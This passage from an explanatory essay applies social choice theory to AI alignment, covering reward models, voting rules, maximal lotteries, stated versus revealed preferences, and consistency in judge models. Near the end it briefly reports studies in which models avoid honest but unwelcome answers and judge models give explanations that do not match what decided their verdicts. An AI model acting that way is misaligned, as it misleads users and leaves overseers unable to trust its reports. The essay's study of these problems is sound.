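- The result is complete and transitive, so it is a weak ordering.
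- If everyone prefers x to y, the result ranks x above y.
- The order of x and y in the result depends only on how each voter ranks x against y. Economists call this condition independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Only a dictatorship meets all four conditions. In a dictatorship, one voter's strict preferences always become the collective ones, whatever the others think.

A reward model always produces a weak ordering, so a developer who builds one from people's rankings must give up one of the other conditions or accept a dictator. Conitzer and colleagues say the usual lesson is to weaken the fourth condition, so that the order of x and y can depend partly on what people think of z.

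A developer may want one principle to be a dictator in Arrow's sense. Under "correct first, then shorter", correctness is the dictator, because length matters only when two outputs are equally correct. This rule meets all four conditions. Few people would object to it for a factual question, but they would object if the dictator were one of the labellers.

Arrow's theorem requires a rule to work for every combination of rankings, so it doesn't show that cycles are common. Real disagreements may be more orderly. If an odd number of readers disagree only about length, and each prefers answers closer to her own ideal length, majority verdicts never form a cycle. The theorem also covers only rules that use rankings alone. It doesn't apply to a rubric that gives 3 points for correctness and 1 for brevity, because the points also express how much each criterion matters, though the developer then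 has to justify them.

### Why a fitted score follows the Borda count

The Borda count can also be calculated without points for places, by adding up how often each option wins against each of the others. When comparisons are evenly sampled, Bradley–Terry scores rank the outputs in the same order. At the best fit, the labels' upward and downward pushes on each output's score cancel, as they did for the four labels comparing a with b, so each output's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If we also count half a win for each output against itself, every output is compared with the same set of outputs, so its predicted number of wins depends only on its own score and rises with it. An output with more wins therefore has a higher score.

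*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, gives a short proof and traces the underlying identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's work on tournaments. The proof assumes that the developer knows what share of people prefer each output in every pair and can give each output any score.

The result is also relevant to constitutional AI, where Anthropic's researchers originally drew one principle at random for each comparison. Over many comparisons, an output's wins therefore reflect how many principles it is preferred under, and a fitted score ranks outputs roughly by a Borda count that treats each principle as a voter.

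Suppose three of five readers rank outputs a, b and c by "correct first, then shorter" and the other two rank them by friendliness. The first group's order is a, b, c, and the second group's is b, c, a.

| Output | Votes against a | Votes against b | Votes against c | Total | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1.24 |
| b | 2 | – | 5 | 7 | 1.55 |
| c | 2 | 0 | – | 2 | 0 |

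Three of the five readers put a first, and a beats both rivals by 3 votes to 2. The fitted score nevertheless ranks b first. It predicts that 42% of readers will choose a over b, when 60% do. If the developer leaves out c, the score ranks a first. The order of a and b therefore depends on whether the data include c, which no reader puts first, and this violates Arrow's fourth condition.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, tested the same pattern of votes on a neural reward model. They generated 2,048 comparisons from an imaginary population in which three people in five preferred blue to red and red to green, while the others preferred red to green and green to blue. They fitted a reward model to these comparisons and used it to train Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to name its favourite colour. The model almost always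 named red, but when they removed green from the options, it named blue. The experiment confirms that the mathematics holds in an actual training run, but with one prompt and three one-word answers, it was much simpler than ordinary reward modelling.

Option b may be the right winner, since every reader ranks it first or second, while two readers rank a last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable options over options that divide people. Critics reply that it favours bland options.

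The developer may also change the winner without noticing by reducing several people's labels for a pair to the majority's choice before fitting a score. Halpern and colleagues note that many projects do this. The fitted scores then rank outputs by how many majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. Output a wins two contests, b one and c none, so a comes first. The drawback is that a 3–2 majority counts as much as a unanimous one.

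### When every voter agrees and the score does not

Pareto optimality, Arrow's third condition, is much weaker than a requirement to follow the majority. It requires only that if every voter prefers one output to another, the combined ranking must put that output higher. The Borda count meets this condition because if every voter prefers b to c, b gets all the votes in their direct contest and at least as many votes as c against any third output. Bradley–Terry scores therefore also meet it, as long as the developer can give each output its own score.

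A real reward model can't set each output's score independently, because it computes scores from embeddings. In the simplest version, a linear reward, it multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a linear reward fitted with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, or with any of a broad family of similar losses, can rank B above A even when every voter prefers A. The proof assumes that the developer has every voter's complete ranking, so more labels from the same voters wouldn't prevent this.

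One example uses six answers, three that are far apart and a near copy of each. Two groups of voters rank the three main answers in opposite orders, but both prefer one of the copies to its original. The comparisons between distant answers largely determine the weights, and with those weights the copy scores lower than its original.

Hollender and Kraiczy show the cause with a single voter and three answers. Call them A, B and C, to keep them apart from the four answers to the factual question, and describe each by two numbers: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 0) and C = (−0.1, 0.1). Let the voter's weights be 0.5 and 1. Her scores are then

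- A: 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0.5
- B: 0
- C: 0.5 × (−0.1) + 1 × 0.1 = 0.05

So the voter prefers A to C and C to B. The developer sees all three comparisons and fits weights θ₁ and θ₂, subject to θ₁² + θ₂² = 1. The table compares the loss at the voter's own weights, rescaled to meet this constraint, with the loss at the best fit.

| Comparison | Loss at the voter's weights (0.447, 0.894) | Loss at the best fit (0.998, 0.055) |
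|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.494 | 0.314 |
| A over C | 0.512 | 0.289 |
| C over B | 0.671 | 0.741 |
| Total | 1.677 | 1.344 |

The best fit gives A a score of 0.998, B a score of 0 and C a score of −0.094. This ranks B above C, although the only voter prefers C to B and her own weights would have ranked all three answers correctly.

The loss falls as the gap between a chosen answer and a rejected one grows, even when the two are already in the right order. Answer A lies far from the other two, so turning the weights towards it widens two large gaps. Answers B and C lie close together, so putting them in the wrong order adds little to the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the fixed size of the weights to a budget that the fit spends where the distances are longest.

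If the weights could grow without limit, the developer could keep the voter's own direction and make all three losses as small as she liked. The failure therefore occurs with one voter only if the developer limits the weights. Disagreement among several voters can also create a limit, because when some labels favour A over B and others favour B over A, a very large gap in either direction produces a large loss on the labels that favour the other output.

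### Larger models and better data

Pareto optimality can also fail with more flexible reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for rewards that are polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width from two units up, provided that the network's parameters stay within certain bounds. They conjecture that the same is true of transformers, the networks behind language models.

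These proofs fix the size of the model first and then construct answers on which it fails. The construction takes 8 answers for a polynomial of degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The proofs therefore do not show how often a large model fails on the data that developers collect.

The failure disappears for linear rewards if the data are ideal. Subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's turns each comparison into an arrow. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a fitted linear reward is Pareto optimal if these arrows all have the same length and point equally often in every direction, and if at least two voters differ. The guarantee also covers pairs nobody has compared. Uniform directions aren't enough if the lengths vary.

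The developer can easily equalise the lengths by rescaling each arrow before she computes the loss. In the example with A, B and C, this puts C above B, but only by a tiny margin, because two of the three arrows still point in almost the same direction. To even out the directions, she would have to reweight comparisons or collect new ones, which could be a lot of work when an embedding has hundreds of numbers.

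Even with ideal data, the reward may not follow the majority, and Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it always should. If 51% of votes reflect one set of weights and 49% another, following the majority means adopting the first set entirely, then switching to the second if a few votes change. A compromise between the two may be better.

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy measured the failure on human rankings in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026). Their data came from the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts statements for groups to consider. Five people ranked four statements on each question. The researchers took random samples of 500 questions, turned each statement into an embedding of 768 numbers, and fitted a linear reward with the Bradley–Terry loss. The fitted reward reversed 2.24% of the unanimous verdicts and 22.71% of the other majority verdicts.

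The first figure comes from the linear form of the reward or from an imperfect fit, because scores that could vary freely would never reverse a unanimous verdict. Some of the other reversals would occur even with free scores, because the Borda count and the majority can disagree. The percentages may not carry over to the reward models developers use, because the embeddings were fixed in advance and developers often train them with the rest of the model.

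### Building voting rules into the reward

One remedy is to replace the loss with a voting rule that respects majorities. Ge and colleagues first tried a loss that penalises disagreement with the majority instead of with each voter. It reproduces the majority's ranking whenever a linear reward can, but it can still reverse a unanimous preference. They prove that every rule for linear rewards can do this if it uses only which side has the majority in each comparison. A linear reward can't produce every ranking. If three embeddings lie on a line, for example, it can produce only two of the six strict rankings. When no linear reward can produce the majority's ranking, the rule has to reverse at least one majority preference, and it has no information to distinguish a narrow majority from a unanimous one.

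Their solution starts from the Copeland rule and fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the answers that a linear reward could place there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one that beats the most other answers by majority vote. The resulting ranking is Pareto optimal, and it matches the majority's ranking when a linear reward can produce that ranking.

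This method takes a lot of computation, because with 2,000 answers the developer might have to solve about two million small optimisation problems. She also needs to know the majority's choice for every pair of answers, although an answer in an ordinary dataset typically appears in only one comparison. The method assumes that each voter's own ranking comes from a linear reward. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the method returns nothing if no linear reward can agree with all the unanimous verdicts. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and don't claim that the method outperforms current practice.

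Nasipuri and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation and tolerates some violations. They add a separate correction to each answer's linear score, so that the corrected scores can agree with every unanimous verdict and most majority verdicts. If the majority verdicts form a cycle, they drop some of them. A program then looks for weights that need only small corrections and violate few verdicts even without the corrections. The developer keeps only the weights, because new answers have no corrections.

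On the Habermas Machine data, the resulting weights reversed 0.44% of unanimous verdicts and 1.72% of the other majority verdicts. The optimisation took about 12 minutes, compared with 50 for the Bradley–Terry fit. However, the researchers counted reversals among the same verdicts they had used to find the weights, so the reversal rates don't show how well the method ranks new statements.

### Giving near-copies less weight

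Another remedy keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but changes the weight of each comparison. An output's Borda count depends on which other outputs it is compared with, so the result can change when several of them are versions of one answer, which language models produce very often.

Answer d, for instance, is a rewording of a. Suppose the developer includes d and two more rewordings of a, and the five readers are indifferent between all four versions. If a tie counts as half a vote for each side, a's total rises from 6 votes to 13.5 and b's from 7 to 13. This moves a from second place to first, although no reader has changed her mind about a, b or c.

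Halpern and colleagues describe a solution by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues, who give each output a weight that depends on how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other output. Near-copies share this space, so each counts for less. If the four versions of a each have a quarter of the weight that a had on its own, b comes first again. Procaccia and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, adding a near-copy barely changes the scores when outputs are weighted this way.

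This guarantee requires the developer to define closeness. A correct answer and a wrong one may differ in a single digit, so a measure based on wording could classify them as copies.

### Training towards a mixture of answers

When majority preferences form a cycle, every output loses to some other output. A maximal lottery gives each output a probability instead of picking one winner. The probabilities are set so that an output drawn from the lottery gets, on average, at least as many votes as any rival it is compared with.

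For the 23 voters, the maximal lottery picks x with probability 3/11, y with 7/11 and z with 1/11. Against x, y loses by 1 vote and z wins by 7, so the lottery ties with x, with an average margin of (7/11) × (−1) + (1/11) × 7 = 0. It also ties with y and with z. If one output beats all the others, the lottery always picks it, so for the five readers it always picks output a.

In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a language model against an opponent and rewards it according to how likely people are to prefer its answer to the opponent's. In later versions, the opponent is often the model itself. The method needs a model of pairwise preferences, which can contain cycles, instead of a single score for each output. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that the best strategy in this contest is a maximal lottery if indifferent people choose at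 random.

They also trained Gemma 2 2B with a method of this type on colour preferences. It almost always named blue, the majority's favourite, whether or not green was an option. When the preferences formed a cycle, it named each colour about a third of the time. The model trained with an ordinary reward settled on green in that case, even though green had no more support than the other colours.

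Halpern and colleagues also report a theoretical advantage of Nash learning found by Paul Gölz and colleagues. Suppose that each person's satisfaction with an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula after multiplying the difference in satisfaction by a number η. The larger η is, the more reliably they pick the answer they like better. For large η, the best possible average satisfaction is at most about η/2 times what Nash learning achieves. No method that gets one comparison per person can guarantee a smaller ratio. For an ordinary fitted reward without a drift penalty, the ratio can be at least about η. These results concern the worst case and don't show which method does better on typical data.

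Maximal lotteries also have drawbacks. Users who ask the same question may get different answers. A narrow majority can determine every answer, as when the two readers who rank a last never see b. The drift penalty used in practice also keeps the trained model from matching the maximal lottery exactly.

The most serious problem arises when the votes represent principles rather than people. For the cycle between correctness, brevity and friendliness, the maximal lottery picks each output a third of the time, including c, which is wrong. That may be fair to three people who disagree, but principles don't need equal weight, and a developer who cares about the facts should give correctness priority before any vote.

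For people, the remaining difficulty is that a vote doesn't record how strongly someone feels. If half of them choose a over b, everyone may be nearly indifferent, or there may be two camps that each strongly dislike the other's choice. Halpern and colleagues explain that no rule for combining votes can distinguish these cases from one comparison per person. Two comparisons per person are enough under some assumptions about people's preferences.

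A developer can also fit a separate reward to each group or user instead of combining everyone's preferences. Three of the five readers would then get a, and the other two would get b. This requires enough labels from each group or user to learn what they want. Halpern and colleagues warn that it may also narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

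## Whether people can state what they would choose

A developer who wants to fit a reward to each reader can ask readers to write down what they want, or she can record which answers they pick.

A written statement such as "correct first, then shorter" can be exact and cover cases that haven't come up yet, whereas many different rules can fit the same ten recorded choices. But people leave things out of their statements. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may pick one with an extremely long layover, which she would never have chosen herself but didn't think to rule out.

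Economists call the preferences that people's actual choices show their revealed preferences, as opposed to stated ones, which include most labels.

### An experiment with lotteries

Ellis and Huang compared how well an AI agent can predict people's choices from each kind of information. Their 267 subjects, all US adults, completed four steps.

1. The subject chose between two lotteries in each of 13 pairs.
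2. She wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries for her. She could look back at her choices and had to spend at least a minute on the task.
3. She decided whether an agent acting for her should work from her choices or from her prompt.
4. She made her own choices in 13 new pairs that resembled the first ones.

For each subject, the researchers set up two agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, one that saw only her 13 choices and one that saw only her prompt. Her bonus could depend on her own new choices or on those an agent made for her, so she had a reason to choose sincerely and to write a useful prompt.

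| What the agent knew | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the subject | 65% |
| Her choices in two easy pairs | 68% |
| The prompt she wrote | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The gap between 74% with choices and 71% with prompts is statistically significant but small, at about 0.4 of a choice in 13. It looks larger against the 65% baseline, which choices raised by nine percentage points and prompts by six. Two choices from the harder pairs, where neither lottery was obviously better, were enough to match a prompt. Making two choices is also much less work than writing a prompt of 239 characters, the average length.

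Claude's prompts were over six times as long as the human ones and used the words "expected" and "value" far more often. They did about as well as the choices themselves, so text can convey most of what 13 choices reveal. The subjects had the same choices in front of them but wrote less useful instructions. The result depends on which model writes the prompts, though. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, its prompts scored 71%, no better than the human ones.

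The choice-based agent had its largest advantage over the prompt-based agent for people whose preferences are hard to sum up. Suppose someone prefers $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $40, but prefers a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four. Under expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, that shouldn't change which option she prefers. Many people reverse their preference anyway, and Ellis and Huang counted up to four such reversals per subject. The two agents did about equally well for subjects with no reversals. Each reversal lowered the prompt-based agent's accuracy by 4.1 percentage points and the choice-based agent's by 2.6. This may be because a person with these preferences has to describe how she treats probabilities as well as how much she values money, while her choices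 reflect both without her having to separate them.

The choice-based agent did better for 46% of subjects, the prompt-based agent did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Subjects couldn't tell which agent would work better for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the better one, which is not significantly different from chance. A developer therefore shouldn't rely on users to pick the method, but could hold back some of each user's choices and test both methods on those choices.

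### From lotteries to answers

Lotteries suit this kind of experiment because a few numbers describe them completely and the person who chooses one receives the money. Language model outputs differ in far more ways. Written instructions might work worse for poems than for lotteries, but they might work better for the factual question, because people ordinarily use words like "correct" and "short", while many have no word for expected value.

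The experiment also used new lotteries designed to resemble the old ones, which made past choices a better guide. A principle should be most useful when new cases differ from old ones, but the experiment didn't test this.

A bigger difference between written principles and choices is that a choice between answers can rest on a mistake. If a reader picks a wrong answer because she doesn't know the relevant fact, her choice isn't evidence that she likes errors. The principle "put correctness first" describes what she wants more accurately than her choice does.

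The experiment also can't show that labels are better than principles, because its choices had consequences, unlike most labels. In a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that labellers often have no settled view and make one up on the spot from whatever cues are available. When they removed the least consistent labellers from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistent labellers may have a preference and simply be careless, but either way their labels are a poor guide to what they would choose.

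A model has to interpret written statements, which adds another source of error. The 71% for human prompts depends on how Claude interpreted the prompts as well as on how the subjects wrote them. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines systems that turn a person's description of her preferences into scores or comparisons, and finds that the resulting judgements are sometimes inconsistent with each other.

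### Changing how people label

If people's labels don't fit the formula a developer assumes, she can change the formula or try to change the labels. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change the labels in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Subjects learned the rules of a simple game and then compared short paths through it. In the game, a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal.

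Reward learning usually assumes that people prefer the path with more points. They may instead prefer the path with less regret, meaning the one that loses fewer points relative to the best possible play. Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the goal, so the best possible total is 50 − 5 = 45. Path 1 collects a coin in three moves but ends six moves from the goal. Path 2 spends its three moves heading straight for the goal.

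| | Points on the path | Best points still available | Total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path 1 | −3 + 1 = −2 | 50 − 6 = 44 | 42 | 3 |
| Path 2 | −3 | 50 − 2 = 48 | 45 | 0 |

Path 1 has more points and path 2 has less regret, so the same label leads to different conclusions about what a person values, depending on whether the developer assumes people compare points or regret. Researchers tried to move people towards one basis or the other by displaying each path's points or regret, training subjects to calculate one of these, or rewording the question. They replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

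| Intervention | Labels fit points better? | Labels fit regret better? |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | yes | yes |
| Training | yes | yes |
| Training, then labelling in a different game | yes | no |
| Rewording the question | yes, slightly | no significant change |

The groups had about 40 people each for the first intervention but only nine or ten for the others, so the results for training and wording are less certain. In most cases the new labels also produced a better reward function, but training people to add up points made the reward function worse. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question worded to move people towards a third assumption significantly moved them towards regret instead.

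These assumptions differ only when people judge a sequence of steps. Most language model training compares single answers, so the findings would matter more for long conversations or for agents that carry out tasks.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that such interventions change only how people express their values, rather than the values themselves. That is plausible in the game, where every subject learned the same point system and the researchers could check each learned reward against it. Nobody has such a standard for the choice between a and b. A labeller who likes the 120 words of b will still pick a if asked "Which answer wastes less of the reader's time?" Her answer is correct, but a developer would be wrong to record it as a preference for a.

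Whether training labellers is a problem depends on what their labels are for. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), technical reports often don't fully explain the choices behind their labelling procedures. If labellers apply the developer's own standard, she can train them as she would any employee. If they stand in for future users, training them may replace the users' opinions with hers. She could check by randomly choosing which labellers to train, and later letting all of them choose between answers to their own questions. If both groups choose alike, the training changed only the labels, and if they differ, it probably changed what the labellers want.

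### Adding reasons and general values

A developer can also ask people to explain their choices. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, show how misleading a label can be without an explanation. A user tells a chatbot "I have a flurk in my glooben!", and two answers both politely ask what this means. The labeller preferred the longer one, and her written reasons were about tone. She found the shorter one dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase the problem in English. Without those reasons, a developer might have inferred a principle in favour of detail.

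Labellers' choices also give little evidence about problems that seldom arise. A labeller can't show that she objects to slurs if neither answer contains one. Bell and colleagues' method, Grounded Constitutional AI, therefore combines the reasons labellers gave for particular choices in HelpSteer2, a public dataset, with survey answers about what principles AI should follow whatever its task. Words related to fairness appeared in 11.5% of the survey answers but only 0.7% of the labellers' reasons.

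The method adapts Inverse Constitutional AI, which works from labels alone. A language model first rewrites each reason or survey answer as one or more principles. The method then groups similar principles and summarises the most typical ones in each group, whereas Inverse Constitutional AI keeps one at random. Finally, a program selects the best summaries, half from each source.

The last step differs between the two sources. A principle based on reasons is scored on how well it predicts people's labels, by dividing the number of correct predictions by the number of relevant pairs plus 9. A principle that is right about all three of its relevant pairs scores 3/12 = 0.25, while one that is right about 240 of 300 scores 240/309 ≈ 0.78. Survey answers have no labels to predict, so the program prefers groups whose members are closest in meaning, assuming that this indicates agreement.

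The researchers compared the resulting ten principles with ten from Inverse Constitutional AI. Of 51 participants who read both lists, 41 preferred the new one for themselves, and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. Another 50 people, who rated the principles one at a time, agreed with those from both lists about equally. The largest difference, on fairness, favoured the Inverse Constitutional AI list. Bell and colleagues conclude that people care about how a constitution works as a whole.

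Since the new list added both reasons and general values, the comparison can't fully separate their effects. The participants' comments suggest that the general values mattered more. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness came with a preference for the new list, and these topics came up much more often in the survey answers. The benefit of asking for reasons is therefore less certain.

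Choosing between two constitutions is also just a stated preference. Bell and colleagues trained a small model on each constitution, and the two models scored almost the same on tests of knowledge and social bias. They differed more on 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, where the researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the new model's answers and 37% of the other's. The participants didn't compare the models' answers, because the researchers considered the prompts too toxic to show them.

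People's reasons can be wrong as well. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) asked 50 people to choose between AI-written texts and, in 200 trials, swapped the two texts before asking for an explanation. Some participants didn't report the swap and defended the text they had rejected. Others didn't report it either, but gave reasons that fitted their original choice. This is a good argument for testing people's reasons against labels, as Bell and colleagues do in their last step, before turning those reasons into rules.

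### When a statement should outweigh a choice

The lottery experiment measures the accuracy of a person's statement by whether it matches her later choices. But a statement may describe what someone wants better than a choice made out of vanity or impatience. A reader may say that she wants a chatbot to correct her mistakes and still pick the answer that agrees with her. A student may ask for hints and then click on the full solution. Ellis and Huang acknowledge this difficulty and give the example of present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards, which may make it unclear what a person truly prefers.

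Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Treiman and others in which annotators changed their responses when they thought a system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach the system the norms they wanted it to have.

One reply is that statements are distorted too. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) note in *Alignment Revisited* that they tend to reflect ideals, intentions or what sounds respectable. A person can say she wants full explanations without having to read any at the time. If she then picks the 40-word answer nine times out of ten, she may have been wrong about what she prefers. And if a developer can overrule people's choices in the name of their deeper wishes, the developer can dismiss any unwelcome choice as a moment of weakness.

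I find neither side convincing as a general rule, and a developer doesn't need one for every case.

When a person's stated principle conflicts with their choices, a researcher can show them the conflict and ask whether to change the principle or disregard the choices. For example, the person may have asked for full explanations but kept picking short answers. Their reply is another statement, but they make it after seeing both the principle and the choices.

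Without a step that resolves conflicts between a person's choices and her written instructions, the outcome depends on the model that receives both. Ellis and Huang gave agents a subject's choices and her prompt. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time.

### Judge models that state one priority and follow another

A developer who tells a judge model to put correctness first needs to know whether it does, because the judge may repeat the principle in its explanation and still choose between outputs based on their length.

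Gu and colleagues asked language models general questions and then put them in specific situations. GPT-4.1 said it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It chose to have a car swerve into one person to spare five, but it did not choose to have the car swerve into two. Across all the questions, the rate at which GPT-4.1 followed a given principle differed by an average of 37 percentage points between general questions and specific situations. The average difference for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was 36 points. Some of these differences may not be contradictions, since accepting the sacrifice of one person does not commit a model to sacrificing two.

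Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that these situations were hypothetical, so nothing followed from the model's choice. They had 20 models choose between tasks and then start the chosen task. The models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't want to hear. According to the fitted scores, a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. But choosing which question to answer is different from judging answers, so this doesn't show that the same models would rate an honest answer lower.

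The size of the gap also depends on whether a model may decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract and then choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. The researchers ranked the values by each set of replies and measured the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. When models always had to choose, the results varied widely. Allowing "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons raised the correlation, from about 0.2 to 0.7 for one large Llama model. Allowing neutral replies in the dilemmas too lowered it to about zero or below for many models.

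The researchers excluded neutral replies from the rankings, which left only firm preferences in the abstract comparisons. In the dilemmas, some models were neutral so often that few choices remained to rank. A match near zero therefore doesn't show that these models acted against their stated values. Forcing a choice has the same drawback here as forcing a labeller to pick between a and d.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking of the values into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This made a few models more consistent with their ranking, but it made many others less consistent, including all the Claude models tested. A judge with one short principle has an easier task than one with 16 ranked values, but a developer can't assume that a judge will follow a written order of priority.

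Asking the judge what decided its verdict doesn't solve the problem. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options and name the attribute that mattered most. The options were, for example, drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety and two other attributes. They estimated a weight for each attribute from earlier choices and multiplied it by the difference between the options on that attribute. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1 and safety 1.5, and drug A is two levels better on efficacy and one level worse on safety. Efficacy then contributes 2 points for A and safety 1.5 against, so the formula predicts A, with efficacy as the deciding attribute.

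The formula predicted 80% of new choices, but the attribute it identified matched the one the model named only 61% of the time. Asking the model to score each attribute separately gave almost the same result. The formula only estimates what drove the choice, so some of the mismatches may come from errors in the formula. Still, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found a similar problem by changing irrelevant details, such as an author's age or where a text came from. Judges rarely mentioned these details, even when changing them sharply altered the verdict.

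A developer can therefore learn more from a judge's choices than from its explanations. To test whether a judge follows "correct first", she can pair correct answers with wrong ones that are shorter, friendlier or better formatted, and count how often the correct answer wins. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes a related test for criteria that conflict. Two answers are correct, but one is complete and the other concise, and the rubric doesn't rank these qualities, so the judge should decline to name a winner. In one version the judge reads the answers, and in another it sees only which answer meets each criterion. If it names a winner in the second version, it must have added a priority that the rubric doesn't contain, because it had no answers to misread.
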